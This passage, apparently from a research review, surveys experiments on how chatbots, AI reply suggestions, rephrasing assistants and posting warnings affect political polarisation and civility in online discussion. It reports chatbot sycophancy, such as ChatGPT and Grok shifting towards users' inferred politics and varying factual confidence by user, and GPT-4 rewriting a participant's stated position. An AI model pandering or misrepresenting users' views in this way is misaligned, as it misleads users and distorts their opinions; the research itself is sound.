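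The affective gap averaged 47.5 points before a conversation of up to four exchanges. Afterwards, compared with people who had talked with an agreeing ally, the gap was 5.3 points smaller among those who had talked with an agreeing opponent, 3.1 points smaller among those who had talked with a disagreeing ally, and 3.0 points smaller among those who had talked with a disagreeing opponent. Among Republicans, only the agreeing opponent had a reliable effect.

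Everyone in the experiment talked with a chatbot, so these figures compare one conversation with another. Research on sycophancy suggests that an agreeing ally might make people more partisan. If so, part of the 5.3-point difference is harm done by the agreeing ally. Kim and colleagues treat the agreeing ally as the normal state of political talk, so the comparison is useful, but it does not show how a chat with an agreeing opponent would affect someone who would otherwise not have chatted at all.

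When the researchers surveyed 1,627 of the participants again at least four weeks later, the differences in feeling had gone. The only remaining effect was that people whose own-party chatbot had disagreed with them still thought their party stood further from their own position. Participants had also enjoyed the other conversations less than the one with an own-party chatbot that agreed with them, so few would be likely to seek out those other kinds again.

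The format of a conversation can matter as much as the chatbot's opinion. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) told 527 Americans to argue for or against their own view of a political issue. Of these, 469 argued with a chatbot that took the opposite side, in either a competitive debate or a cooperative discussion, and the other 58 wrote an essay alone.

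People who defended their own view while a chatbot argued the opposing case ended with a smaller difference between their feelings about those who agreed and those who disagreed with them. This difference was 0.21 standard deviations smaller than among people who argued against their own view, although classroom research had suggested that arguing against oneself would work better. Defending their own view to a chatbot also moved people's opinions towards the other side by 0.43 standard deviations more than defending it in an essay.

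People who argued against their own view with the chatbot came away understanding the other side's perspective less than people who wrote the same case as an essay, by 0.53 standard deviations, perhaps because the chatbot supplied arguments they already believed. A cooperative discussion reduced their dislike of opponents more than a debate did. Over the following two weeks, the chatbot group became slightly more inclined to consider other perspectives in general, but the researchers had not planned that analysis, and the essay group used for comparison had only 10 people.

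When Zhu and colleagues pooled all the formats, talking with a chatbot improved feelings towards the other side no more than writing an essay did. Among people who defended their own view, talking with a chatbot reduced support for democratic norms compared with essay writing. Both comparisons are uncertain because few participants wrote essays. Someone in an online argument could come close to the format that worked best by asking a chatbot for the case against their own position, though people tend to look for evidence that supports what they already think.

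### Human conversations fade too

Conversations between people have similar limits. Santoro and Broockman (2022), in *The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization*, paired Democrats with Republicans for video calls of about 12 minutes about their perfect day. Only some of the 478 participants learned that their partner supported the other party. Afterwards, those who knew rated that party's voters 9 degrees warmer on the feeling thermometer than those who did not. Three months later the difference had disappeared.

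In a second experiment, with 338 people, talking about a perfect day again made people warmer towards the other party, but talking about what they liked in their own party or disliked in the other had no reliable effect.

The 9 degrees is about twice the extra warmth that the agreeing-opponent chatbot produced, but the two experiments used different comparison groups, so the difference does not show that people are twice as effective as chatbots. Both experiments suggest that people warm to opponents who turn out to be like them. Santoro and Broockman had expected the effect to fade, because after the call people return to the social settings that polarised them. Similarly, a forum member might have one friendly chat and then go back to a hostile thread every evening.

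### Do chatbots pull opinion towards the middle?

Most of these experiments cover single sessions, but many people now use chatbots routinely. *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?* (Kotran, 2026) reports that Pew Research Center surveys found that a quarter of American adults use a chatbot daily and 42% use one to search for information. Commentators disagree about how this will affect public opinion.

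The optimists point out that developers train their models on much the same text. Matthews argues in *Pro-social media* that the models therefore give similar accounts of reality, and often keep giving them even to people who don't want to hear them. He calls LLMs a "converging" medium, in contrast to technologies that drive people apart by giving them more varied accounts of the facts.

Building on this, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that LLMs could undo much of the damage done by social media by moving people's information back towards evidence and expertise, according to the Ukrainian news site Hvylya. A second Hvylya article reports his view that social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to views that established institutions had kept out. Kotran adds that developers have a commercial reason to provide accurate answers, because their most important customers are businesses,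 which need them.

In March 2026 John Burn-Murdoch of the Financial Times used a simulation to estimate how chatbots change people's political views. The organisational scientist James Rosen-Birch describes the method critically in UnHerd (2026). Burn-Murdoch had LLMs play users, half of them with views drawn from survey data, and discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He then calculated each simulated user's new position as a weighted average of their original view (80%) and the chatbot's answer (20%). He concluded that chatbots nudge people away from the extremes and towards moderate, expert-backed positions.

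The formula itself accounts for much of the result, because it moves each user a fifth of the way toward the chatbot's answer. If one user starts at 10 and another at 90 on a scale of 0 to 100, and the chatbot gives both the answer 45, they move to 17 and 81, narrowing the gap from 80 points to 64. Any answer given to both users would narrow the gap by a fifth. If the chatbot tells the first user 20 and the second 80, the gap only narrows to 76, and if it repeats each user's own view, nothing changes. The gap can widen only if the chatbot's answers are more extreme than the users' views. The formula therefore can't reproduce the finding of Rathje, Ye and colleagues that agreement alone makes people more extreme.

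Rosen-Birch also objects to the 20% figure. Burn-Murdoch based it on experiments in which researchers told LLMs to persuade people, and ordinary chatbots have no such instruction. It is also unclear whether an LLM simulating a user changes its stated views as a person would.

Better evidence for convergence comes from real people. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, studied 2,144 Americans who held at least one of six beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control has the benefits its supporters expect or that tax cuts pay for themselves. Each had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1 about one such belief. Agreement with it fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4, among Democrats and Republicans alike. If left-wing and right-wing voters both give up a mistaken belief for the same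 expert view, their positions should generally move closer together.

A partisan warning weakened the effect. Some participants first read that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party, with a picture of OpenAI's chief executive beside one of that party's politicians. Their beliefs changed 28% less than those of participants who saw no warning, and they wrote more and argued back more. GPT-4.1 had been instructed to persuade participants of the economists' view, unlike a chatbot that someone asks about rent control at home.

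*AI Pandering* (2026) reports conversations between ChatGPT or Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, and LLMs that played people of different political leanings. These simulated users hinted at their politics but never stated them. In 60% to 90% of conversations about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety, the chatbot moved towards the user's initial view. It also recommended different news sources to different users and expressed different degrees of confidence in the same facts. The tendency was strongest with the most extreme users, whom Burn-Murdoch expected chatbots to moderate.

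This evidence concerns what chatbots write and, like Burn-Murdoch's, relies on simulated users. Together with the experiments on agreeable chatbots, it suggests that entrenchment is more likely than convergence when people discuss their political opinions with an ordinary chatbot. Convergence is more likely when a chatbot is instructed to correct a factual mistake and its user has no reason to think it partisan. None of these studies followed the political views of ordinary users for months, though the dispute is about such long-term changes.

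Developers could decide how chatbots affect users' views through training, and they face conflicting commercial pressures. Business customers may want accuracy, as Kotran says. But when Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try an agreeable, a neutral and a challenging chatbot without labels, 54.6% chose to continue with the agreeable one, often because they felt it understood them best. Those who preferred the challenging chatbot more often said it gave the most objective advice.

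## How AI suggestions change small-group discussions

Members of a group react to one another's messages and can leave if they dislike the company, so AI suggestions may affect how much people say and to whom, even if nobody's opinion changes. Two randomised experiments have tested this in live discussions among strangers. Participants could move between groups in one experiment and stayed in fixed groups of five in the other.

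### Discussions that people could leave

Huq, Claggett and Shirado (2025, *From Social Division to Cohesion with AI Message Suggestions*) recruited 557 people through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research, and ran 60 live sessions of 6 to 15 people. Participants first rated their agreement with statements on seven subjects, including gun rights, immigration and Covid restrictions, from −3 (totally disagree) to +3 (totally agree). For each session, the researchers chose the subject on which participants differed most and divided them into chat groups of two to four.

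Each group talked for three minutes without being told to reach agreement. Everyone then chose whether to stay, join another group or start a new one. They did this four times, and the researchers recorded who was in each group after the last switch.

In 20 randomly chosen sessions, people wrote everything themselves. In the other 40, OpenAI's GPT-4o suggested a new message of up to about 20 words whenever somebody in the group posted. Participants could send it with one click, edit it or ignore it. This differs from rephrasing tools such as the one in *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse*, which reworded what one member of a pair had already written.

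Half of these 40 sessions had self-expression suggestions, which the researchers call individual assistance. The model received only the writer's rating and was instructed to argue that view firmly, even if the result was divisive. The other half had group-aware suggestions, or relational assistance. In these sessions, the model also received the other group members' ratings and was instructed to acknowledge their points and look for common ground.

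For a participant who opposed stricter immigration rules, a self-expression suggestion included the line "fear-driven narratives only distract from implementing real, practical solutions". When the same person was among opponents, a group-aware suggestion began with a concession that children's safety was important, followed by the line "supporting migrants can enrich our community in meaningful ways too".

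### A worked example of stance assortativity

The stance assortativity formula given earlier treats people as simply for or against. Huq and colleagues use a version that also counts how strongly people feel. It links any two people who share a group and calculates the correlation between linked people's ratings.

For example, six people with the ratings 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3 could form two groups of three. Because the ratings average zero and everyone has two partners, the calculation simplifies to the average product of the ratings in the six pairs who share a group, divided by the average squared rating, which is 28 / 6, or 4.67.

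| Groups | Products of the pairs | Average product | Stance assortativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) and (−1, −2, −3) | 6, 3, 2 and 2, 3, 6 | 3.67 | 0.79 |
| (3, 2, −1) and (1, −2, −3) | 6, −3, −2 and −2, −3, 6 | 0.33 | 0.07 |
| (3, −1, −2) and (−3, 1, 2) | −3, −6, 2 and −3, −6, 2 | −2.33 | −0.50 |

When the mildest supporter and the mildest opponent swap places, the score drops from 0.79 to 0.07, although nobody has changed their mind. If the groups were drawn at random, the average score would be −0.2, not 0, because each person has only two possible allies but three possible opponents. A single score from such a small gathering is hard to interpret, so the researchers looked at how the score changed from the first round.

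### What happened to the groups

| | No AI | Self-expression suggestions | Group-aware suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 182 | 188 |
| Trend in stance assortativity, per round | +0.017 | +0.007 | −0.039 |
| Trend in distance between groups' opinions, per round | +0.11 | +0.29 | +0.05 |
| Share of messages from GPT-4o | none | 45.1% | 37.0% |
| All messages, compared with no AI | | up to 37.9% more | up to 20.0% more |
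| Self-written messages, compared with no AI | | 24.2% fewer | 24.5% fewer |
| Average tone of messages (−1 to 1) | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

With group-aware suggestions, stance assortativity fell by an average of 0.135 between the first round and the last switch. That is about a fifth of the fall from the single swap in the six-person example, so the groups became somewhat more mixed. Without AI, assortativity stayed level or rose slightly. The two trends differed by 0.056 a round, and the data are compatible with a difference of 0.017 to 0.095. Only 6.4% of participants ever changed their rating, so the change in assortativity came almost entirely from people moving between groups or staying, rather than from people changing one another's minds.

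Self-expression suggestions did not change stance assortativity compared with no AI. However, they made the distance between groups grow faster, by about 0.29 points a round on the seven-point scale, compared with 0.11 without AI.

The abstract of the 2025 version said that such assistance "leads users to segregate into like-minded groups", a stronger claim than this result supports. The November 2026 version describes segregation as largely unchanged. But with only 20 sessions per condition, the data cannot rule out a rise in segregation, relative to no AI, of about 0.12 over four rounds, nearly as large as the fall that group-aware suggestions produced.

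Groups can move apart without people becoming more sorted by opinion if most of them gather in one large group. Participants in every condition gained conversation partners as the rounds went on, and those with self-expression suggestions gained them fastest, while a few people drifted away from the largest group. Suppose eight people with mixed views end up together and two firm opponents leave to form their own group. The average opinions of the two groups are then far apart, but 28 of the 29 pairs of people who share a group are in the mixed one, so the departure hardly changes assortativity. This is probably what happened, and in a real forum it would look like a few hardliners splitting off rather than a division into two camps.

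### From a click to a mixed group

People made no changes to 96.3% of the suggestions they used. The British writers in the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, who had no chat running while they decided, edited far more of theirs. With a conversation under way and a three-minute limit, people seem to either send a suggestion as it is or skip it. Any slant or tone in the model's suggestions therefore reaches the group almost unchanged.

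The suggestions raised the number of messages but reduced the number that people wrote themselves by about a quarter. *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (2026) describes a similar result for an AI facilitator that posts under its own name. Groups of three deciding how to divide money among charities exchanged more messages with a facilitator than without one, but the extra messages came from the facilitator.

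AI use was very uneven. Between 18% and 26% of participants never sent an AI suggestion, and more than 70% used AI for fewer than half of their messages. Participants who relied on AI more tended to send more messages (the correlation was 0.54 for self-expression suggestions and 0.39 for group-aware ones). Much of this is probably because clicking is quicker than typing, though talkative people may also have been keener to use the suggestions. A minority of heavy users can set the tone of a group in which most people write most of their own messages.

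Huq and colleagues measured tone with VADER, a program that rates text from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive) mainly from a list of emotionally loaded words. Messages averaged 0.113 without AI and 0.249 with group-aware suggestions. Even the messages that people in the group-aware sessions typed themselves were 0.047 more positive, which suggests they picked up the tone around them. Their messages were also more polite and had lower toxicity scores.

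About a third of participants switched groups after each round, and the share was much the same with and without AI. The suggestions must therefore have affected which groups people left or joined. To find out how, the researchers used each group's conversation to predict how far apart the opinions of its members would be in the next round. Besides the group's size, its current spread of opinion and the round, the prediction depends on this sum:

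−0.013 × *V* − 1.267 × *T* + 0.042 × *V* × *T*

*V* is the number of messages the group exchanged and *T* is their average tone. The last term is the important one because it links a more mixed group in the next round to the combination of many messages and a friendly tone, not to either alone. Similarly, a separate analysis of whole sessions found that busier sessions became more sorted by opinion unless their messages were also positive.

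This is the weakest link between wording and group structure. In the formula, extra messages go with more mixing only when the tone is above about 0.31 (0.013 / 0.042), and a friendlier tone goes with more mixing only when a group exchanges more than about 30 messages (1.267 / 0.042). The average group exchanged well under 30 messages in a round, and tone in the group-aware sessions averaged between about 0.25 and 0.3, so the pattern comes from unusually busy and friendly groups. The estimate for the last term is also barely distinguishable from zero. The researchers did not assign tone or volume at random, so something else may have shaped both the conversation and the decision to stay.

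There is slightly better evidence for a related effect, on tone. Without AI, people's messages became less positive the further their views were from those of the rest of their group, much as threads with mixed views become more negative on large platforms. With group-aware suggestions, messages hardly became less positive as that distance grew. People have less reason to leave a mixed group if its members stay pleasant to one another.

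Telling people to be pleasant did not have the same effect. In a later round of 20 sessions, 154 people received no AI suggestions but saw a permanent notice asking them to acknowledge others' points and use a cooperative tone. Their messages became slightly more positive, by 0.036 on the VADER scale, but the groups were no more mixed than those without AI. Huq and colleagues ran these sessions separately, so this comparison is less secure than those within the main experiment. Reminders to stay civil were also ineffective in the Reddit experiment by Oswald and colleagues.

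Some people may also have stayed with opponents because the suggestions hid how much they disagreed. The group-aware message about immigration makes its sender sound closer to the other side than their private rating indicates. Stance assortativity is calculated from these ratings, so a group can count as mixed while its members sound fairly alike. Participants were not asked why they stayed or left, so the results can't distinguish people who had come to tolerate a disagreement from people who had not noticed it.

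### Four tools in groups that stayed together

In *The impact of generative AI on social media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2026) put 680 Americans, a sample chosen to represent the US population, into fixed groups of five on a site that worked like Reddit. Each group had three ten-minute discussions, each starting from real Reddit comments. The topics were whether cats or dogs are better, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income, a regular payment from the state to everyone.

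Some groups had no AI, and the others each had one of four tools, all running on GPT-4o. At the end, people rated up to ten of the replies they had received, from 1 to 5, for how much each added to the discussion. The last column of the table compares ratings in the groups with AI to those in the groups without it, adjusting for age, gender, education, work and party.

| Tool | What it offered | Share who tried it | Rating of replies received |
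|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | An assistant beside the thread that answered questions | 94% | −0.18 |
| Feedback | Comments on a draft before posting | 75% | −0.09 |
| Conversation starter | Ideas for how to answer a comment | 72% | −0.29 |
| Suggested replies | Three finished replies: one agreeing, one neutral, one disagreeing | 64% | +0.07 |

Some of the AI tools made people more active, and comments grew longer. But members with the tools also gave one another more "dislike" reactions, which they had to choose deliberately because the site's preset reaction was "love". Participants found the discussions less authentic and of lower quality, and Møller and colleagues report that conversation further down the thread also got worse.

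This harm seems to depend on the tool. Members of groups with conversation starters gave lower ratings to the replies they received, and this was the only drop clearly larger than chance would produce. However, comments that people wrote after using conversation starters had about 35% higher odds of getting an answer.

People who used the suggested replies chose the agreeing one most often. Across the three topics, they picked it 582 times, the neutral one 359 times and the disagreeing one 256 times. In the discussion of basic income, 51% of the chosen replies agreed with the comment they answered and 20% disagreed. In the discussion of cats and dogs, the figures were 43% and 23%, but the difference between the topics could be due to chance.

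The tool offered every position each time, so the preference for agreement came from the users and not from sycophancy in the model. Wang and colleagues found that replies on r/politics they classed as AI-assisted leaned towards the post they answered, and another possible explanation is that people like to agree when it takes one click. However, the instructions listed the agreeing reply first, and people often pick the first option. The count also lacks a comparison with what the same people would have typed unaided.

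As on r/politics, a habit of agreeing can calm a forum or polarise it, depending on whether people mostly reply to opponents or allies. Comment length and dislike counts cannot show which effect was stronger here, and the experiment did not test whether members' views on basic income had moved apart.

The tools also improved their users' opinion of AI. Compared with people who had no AI, those with suggested replies became more inclined to believe that AI can make online discussion more positive and less toxic (by 0.25 points on a five-point scale), and those with the chat assistant became more comfortable with AI on social media (by 0.41 points). People may therefore welcome AI help with their own comments but think less of a discussion that others have written with it.

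### When members suspect one another

In the groups without AI tools, members suspected 13.8% of the other participants of using AI assistance. With AI tools available, the share rose to around 40%.

The suspicion behind the 13.8% figure was probably almost all mistaken, because those groups had no AI tools and the rules forbade outside ones. In the groups with tools, between 64% and 94% of participants tried their tool at least once, so if anything members underestimated how many others had used it. But part of the rise may have come just from knowing that AI was available, since members had it themselves. People can also know roughly how many others use AI without knowing which ones do, as the poor guesses in the smart-reply experiment by Hohenstein and colleagues showed.

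Readers may also suspect people of using AI when they wrote everything themselves. *PeerPen* (2026), a study of a tool that helps volunteers write replies on mental health support forums, calls this an "authorship spillover effect". One participant imagined readers asking, "Am I talking to a person, or just a bot?" The study reports participants' expectations and did not measure the effect. If they are right, better AI replies would not solve the problem, because readers would be reacting to the possibility of AI use, not the quality of the reply.

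Knowing that AI wrote a message can give the majority a reason to ignore it. *Rethinking AI-Mediated Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an experiment with 96 Koreans in groups of four, each with three "senior" members and one "junior" who was in the minority. The groups made business decisions, sometimes with an AI system that passed the junior's views on to the others. The seniors discounted these messages because they did not come from a person, and the juniors felt less safe to speak and less satisfied than those without AI.

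This help increased participation only slightly. According to *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, juniors whose views the AI passed on typed about 709 characters on average, compared with 578 without AI. They did not send more messages, and the difference in characters was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

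In a political group, a member who suspects that two in five people in a thread are posting AI-written text may assume that AI wrote an opponent's gracious concession. This suspicion could cancel some of the gains from friendlier wording.

### Paid strangers and lasting communities

Because participants got their tools at random, these experiments are good evidence of how people react in the first few minutes. In ordinary forums, people choose their own tools, and those who want help arguing may differ from those who want help being polite.

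Participants talked for twelve minutes in total in the experiment by Huq and colleagues, and for thirty in the one by Møller and colleagues. With daily use, either effect could fade as the novelty wears off or build up over time. In earlier studies, the warmth from single friendly conversations faded, but a writing tool built into a forum would be available in every conversation. Neither paper reports how warmly people felt towards political opponents, so even the short-term effect on affective polarisation is unknown.

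The strangers could also leave a group with one click, and they had no friends, reputation or long-running quarrels there. People in a neighbourhood group often can't leave without giving up something they need, so if a discussion becomes unpleasant they may fall silent instead. Paying participants makes this silence harder to observe, because everyone in a paid session has a reason to stay and take part, whereas many members of ordinary forums never write. A tool that encouraged those silent members to post would change a forum far more than one that helped its most active members write faster.

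Members of lasting communities may also be better at spotting AI use. They know how one another write, and they would notice if someone who had always been blunt began to acknowledge everybody's concerns. They could take this as a courtesy or as a sign that the person no longer bothers to write their own messages. Strangers who meet for ten minutes can't make that comparison, so suspicion in a real forum could be more accurate and more personal than in the experiments.

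Finally, Huq and colleagues chose topics that would divide each session, so nearly everyone met people who disagreed with them, which is not the case in many online groups. Among like-minded people, the group-aware suggestions closely resembled the self-expression ones because there were no opposing views to acknowledge. In an established echo chamber, these suggestions would therefore mostly help members say what they already think, and say it more often.

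## Rephrasing tools that aim to make arguments less hostile

Rephrasing tools start from what somebody has already written, and their designers want to keep the argument while making the message less hostile to its reader. The group-aware suggestions in the experiment by Huq and colleagues were instead friendly messages ready to send. Ordinary writing assistants also often make people sound calmer, but without being asked to.

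### An assistant for arguments about guns

*Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* reports an experiment run in October 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out. The 1,574 participants first said whether American gun laws should be stricter, less strict or stay about the same. The researchers then paired people who wanted stricter laws with people who did not, and each pair argued by text.

In randomly chosen pairs, one person had a GPT-3 assistant. It held back that person's first message longer than four words, and then a message in every second turn, whatever the tone. Each time, it offered three rephrasings, and the writer could send one, edit any version or send the original. The researchers planned for each chat to last until the assistant had intervened four times.

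Each version used a technique from research on listening. The examples in this table are invented and start from the message "You people don't care how many children get shot."

| Technique | What it does | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Restating | Repeats the other person's main point to show that it got through | "You're saying that stricter laws would mostly burden people who already follow them. I think they would also save children's lives." |
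| Validating | Accepts that people can hold a different view, without agreeing with it | "I can see that you care a lot about this. I still think stricter laws would save children's lives." |
| Softening | Makes the wording more polite | "I worry that our laws don't do enough to keep children safe." |

According to the article, people accepted 1,798 of the 2,742 suggestions, or about two thirds. But the analysis of wording covers "all 899" messages that a suggestion replaced, which is exactly half of 1,798, so the researchers may have counted each replacement twice.

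After the chat, both people answered five questions about the conversation, such as whether they had felt heard and understood. Four more questions measured what the researchers call democratic reciprocity, the willingness to give opponents as much room to state and defend their views as one wants for oneself.

People whose chat partners had the assistant benefited most. When it offered at least one rephrasing, they rated the conversation about 4 percentage points higher than people in ordinary chats did, and scored about 2.5 points higher on democratic reciprocity. When it offered rephrasings all four times, the gain in reciprocity was about 6 points. The people who used the assistant did not rate the conversation any higher, but their reciprocity rose by nearly as much as their partners'. Views on gun laws changed no more than they did in ordinary chats.

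Only 698 participants (44%) were in chats that reached the planned length. The researchers therefore compared people in chats that lasted long enough for, for example, two suggestions with people in ordinary chats that lasted just as long. This works only if the assistant did not influence who stayed. If impatient people left because it annoyed them, the long chats with an assistant would contain more patient people and get better ratings even if the rephrasing did nothing. The researchers' tests supported their assumption, but the 6-point gain still comes from the minority who finished.

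The gains had also disappeared when the researchers contacted participants again nearly three months later. Neither set of questions is a feeling thermometer, so the experiment shows more respect for opponents' right to speak, but not that participants disliked their opponents less.

The researchers also checked whether the assistant had changed what people were saying. They sorted messages by subject, such as background checks or school safety, and found the same mix before and after rephrasing. This check would miss a change of position, since "ban them all" and "perhaps ban some of them" are about the same subject. Röttger and colleagues later found that newer models made British writers seem more extreme, so this is a concern for any tool that rewrites opinions.

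### Which parts of a message change the reply

Rephrasing an argument politely changes several things at once. In *Understanding the success and failure of online political debate*, Heide-Jørgensen, Eady and Rasmussen (2025) used GPT-4 to test such changes separately. In the summer of 2023 they asked 3,340 supporters of the main British and American parties to write a social media post about a political issue that mattered to them. GPT-4 then wrote a counterargument from an invented user. The counterargument had four parts, and each participant saw a randomly chosen version of each part.

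Each participant wrote a reply, and three people coded it. A reply counted as high quality if it contained no disrespect and no attack on a party, and either gave a clear reason for its position or showed willingness to compromise.

| Part of the counterargument | Better version | Worse version | Gain in high-quality replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tone | Disagrees respectfully | Mocks the reader's position | 9 points |
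| Justification | Cites facts or research | Expresses anger or sadness and gives no argument | 6 points |
| Compromise | Is open to further discussion | Says compromise is unlikely | 5 points |
| Party | Mentions none | Names the writer's party | 4 to 5 points |

Adding these effects together, the researchers estimated that the best combination would roughly double the share of high-quality replies, from 24% to 47%. They also compared the 151 people who saw exactly the best combination with the 148 who saw exactly the worst, and found shares of 47% and 29%, a ratio of 1.6. Groups of that size give only a rough figure, but both methods suggest that changing a few sentences has a large effect.

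People mostly matched the style of the message they received. Mockery brought more disrespectful replies, and evidence brought more reasons in reply. People who received evidence or an offer to talk were also less likely to be rude.

None of this changed people's positions on the issue or how sure they were of them. A respectful tone did not narrow the gap between people's feelings towards the two main parties either. Both a respectful tone and evidence did make people a little more open to other views on the issue, for example by making them less likely to think that opponents were unintelligent. The gun experiment also increased respect for opponents without changing opinions.

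Readers also judged a mocking opponent to be less well informed and more extreme than a respectful one, even though GPT-4 had written the argument separately from the mockery. Softening the tone alone should therefore make people seem more moderate. The British writers with AI assistance sounded calmer but seemed more extreme, so their claims must have become firm enough to outweigh the gentler tone.

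Participants in the study imagined they were on social media and gave a single reply to a stranger. The effects were somewhat larger among people who rarely or never use social media, so regular forum members would probably react less. The gain from evidence was measured against messages that contained no argument.

Using milder words may do much less than showing respect. Feroz and Kunst (2026), in *Can AI Debias the News?*, showed American conservatives opinion headlines from MSNBC, a liberal news channel. In some headlines, an LLM had replaced emotive words with moderate ones. This did not affect how much readers trusted the headline, how complete they thought the story was or how willing they were to consider its view. In a second experiment, the LLM reframed the issue itself, and all three ratings rose without putting off liberal readers. Unlike the real participants, readers simulated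 by six OpenAI models had responded to the milder words in the first experiment.

These results fit together if readers care less about strong language than about whether it is aimed at them. An emotive headline criticises a policy or a politician, while "Utter nonsense", a phrase from the mocking counterarguments, dismisses what the reader has just said. If that is right, a rephrasing tool could leave much of the anger in place and still get most of the benefit. In support of this, evidence and openness to compromise improved replies to mocking messages about as much as replies to polite ones.

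### Whose idea of constructive

Tools that make comments "constructive" need a definition of the word, and the model's definition can differ from the writer's. *Examining Human-AI Collaboration for Co-Writing Constructive Comments Online* (Shahid, Dittgen and colleagues, 2024) studied this with Indian and American participants, using Reddit threads that contained hostile comments about gay people or Muslims.

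In the writing experiment, 103 people each wrote a constructive comment on two threads. About half wrote without AI help. The others wrote a draft of at least 20 words, picked one or more requests from a list (such as "use polite and respectful tone") and had GPT-4 rewrite it. They could accept, edit or reject the rewrite, or ask for another.

In the comments that used GPT-4's text, the average toxicity score fell from 0.18 in the draft to 0.08 in the final version, and the average length rose from 49 words to 73. When other people compared two comments on the same thread that took the same side, they judged the co-written one more constructive 64% of the time. The co-written comments were no more alike than comments people wrote alone, probably because everyone had to write a draft first.

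The drafts were fairly mild because the researchers had asked for constructive comments. The experiment therefore shows what GPT-4 does for people who are already trying to be constructive, but not what it does for people who are very angry.

To see whether the model and the participants meant the same thing by "constructive", the researchers had GPT-4 write comments in two styles, one that argued step by step for a position and one that weighed several viewpoints and looked for a middle way. GPT-4 and another 99 people then judged pairs of these comments.

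| | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the middle-way comment as more constructive | 68% | 84% |
| Share of reasons that cited politeness | 18% | 24% |
| Share of reasons that cited balance between viewpoints | 18% | 25% |

People gave more weight to logic and facts than GPT-4 did. Americans and Indians gave similar reasons, although the researchers had expected cultural differences. The requests that writers chose for GPT-4 also suggest that they valued logic over balance. Only 12% were for balance and middle ground, while relevance, logic and politeness each made up 23%.

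The difference matters most when one side of a thread is attacking the other. For an American thread about gay and transgender people, GPT-4 wrote two comments supporting equal rights. The step-by-step comment cited restrictive laws and described their consequences as real. The middle-way comment was gentler, describing tensions "between tradition and modern values" and expressing hope that neither side would feel silenced, but it did not state that anyone had been wronged.

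One objection to these tools is that civility can silence justified anger. A person who posts an insult about Muslims may be calm, while a Muslim who replies has good reason to be angry. If a tool softens both equally, the person who was insulted gives up more. One Muslim participant accepted GPT-4's neutral wording on an anti-Muslim thread because they suspected their own views might be "too biased to meet the appropriate criteria". Shahid and colleagues worry that people could gradually adjust their opinions to whatever a model treats as constructive. They also cite Carstens and Friess's argument that such tools favour highly educated people, who have more training in the style of argument the tools reward.

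The gun experiment was designed with this objection in mind. It defined a good conversation as one in which people felt respected and understood, partly to avoid making civility the goal. It also let writers keep their own words, as Shahid and colleagues did. But offering a writer three polished alternatives to a blunt sentence is not neutral, especially if a site presents them as better. This definition of a good conversation also serves readers more than writers, and it was the readers who felt that the conversation had gone well.

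GPT-4 sometimes changed a writer's position as well as the tone, even though the researchers had told it what that position was. An Indian participant wanted to protect gay people's rights but opposed same-sex marriage, and GPT-4 wrote in favour of legalising it. This happened mostly to people with mixed views. Participants rejected 13% of the suggestions and asked for a new version of another 11%, some because they found the text "HR-sounding" or too much like an essay. The few who edited a suggestion usually made it less positive and slightly more toxic, which suggests they were restoring something they had meant.

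### Warnings before posting

A warning leaves the wording to the writer, so it cannot misstate anyone's position. *Reconsidering Tweets* (Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico, 2021) reports a test of one on Twitter over six weeks in early 2021. A classifier checked English replies for offensive language as people were about to post them. When it flagged a reply, half of the 219,052 users in the experiment saw their text again and a prompt asking if they wanted to review it. They could edit the reply, delete it or post it unchanged. The other half saw no prompt.

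Users who got the warnings posted 6.4% fewer offensive replies but about as many replies overall. Strangers' answers to their flagged tweets were also slightly less likely to be offensive (2.9% against 3.1%).

After a warning, users posted 69% of the flagged replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and edited 22%. In a sample of 100 edited replies, 37 were less offensive than the originals, 60 were just as offensive and 3 were more offensive. In 23 of the 100, the user had made no real change, and in 18 the user had only disguised a swear word, for example with asterisks. Overall, about 17% of warnings led a user to cancel a reply or make it less offensive.

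The warnings also became less effective with repetition. Users cancelled 11% of their replies at the first warning and a smaller share at each later one. The researchers suggest regularly changing the message's wording or design.

The objection about justified anger applies here too, because the classifier judged only whether a reply was offensive, not what had provoked it. Katsaros and colleagues note that someone defending themselves against an abusive tweet might see the warning as an unfair obstacle. The researchers did not ask users in the experiment how they felt about the warning.

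The main advantage of Twitter's warning prompts was that users did not have to switch them on. Rephrasing tools mostly help people who want help, and these people rarely cause the worst trouble. People who went on to trigger five or more of Twitter's warnings reacted to their first much like people who triggered only one. By 2021, Instagram, Nextdoor, YouTube, Wikipedia, Pinterest and TikTok had introduced similar prompts, although none had published detailed results.

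A voluntary tool can intervene earlier. In *Thread With Caution*, Chang, Schluger and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil (2022) built ConvoWizard, a browser extension for ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum for good-faith debate. It estimates the chance that the next comment will be uncivil, given all the comments so far. They trained its model on comments that the forum's moderators had removed.

When a user clicks "reply", the extension scores the thread and shows a red warning if the risk is above 0.55. It then rescores the thread every five seconds with the user's draft included, but it never suggests any wording. In an invented example, a thread scores 0.60. A draft that begins "You clearly haven't read" might raise the score to 0.72 and turn the panel a deeper red, while a question might lower it to 0.50 and turn the panel green.

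In the main test, which 14 people completed over two months, the extension showed its warnings in a random half of discussions. In tense threads, users spent 9% longer on a reply when they could see the warnings (about 190 seconds against 174), although they didn't write longer replies. Without warnings, the model's risk score for a draft tended to rise slightly as the person wrote, whereas it tended to fall when warnings were shown. These effects are small, come from a handful of volunteers, and don't show whether the discussions stayed civil.

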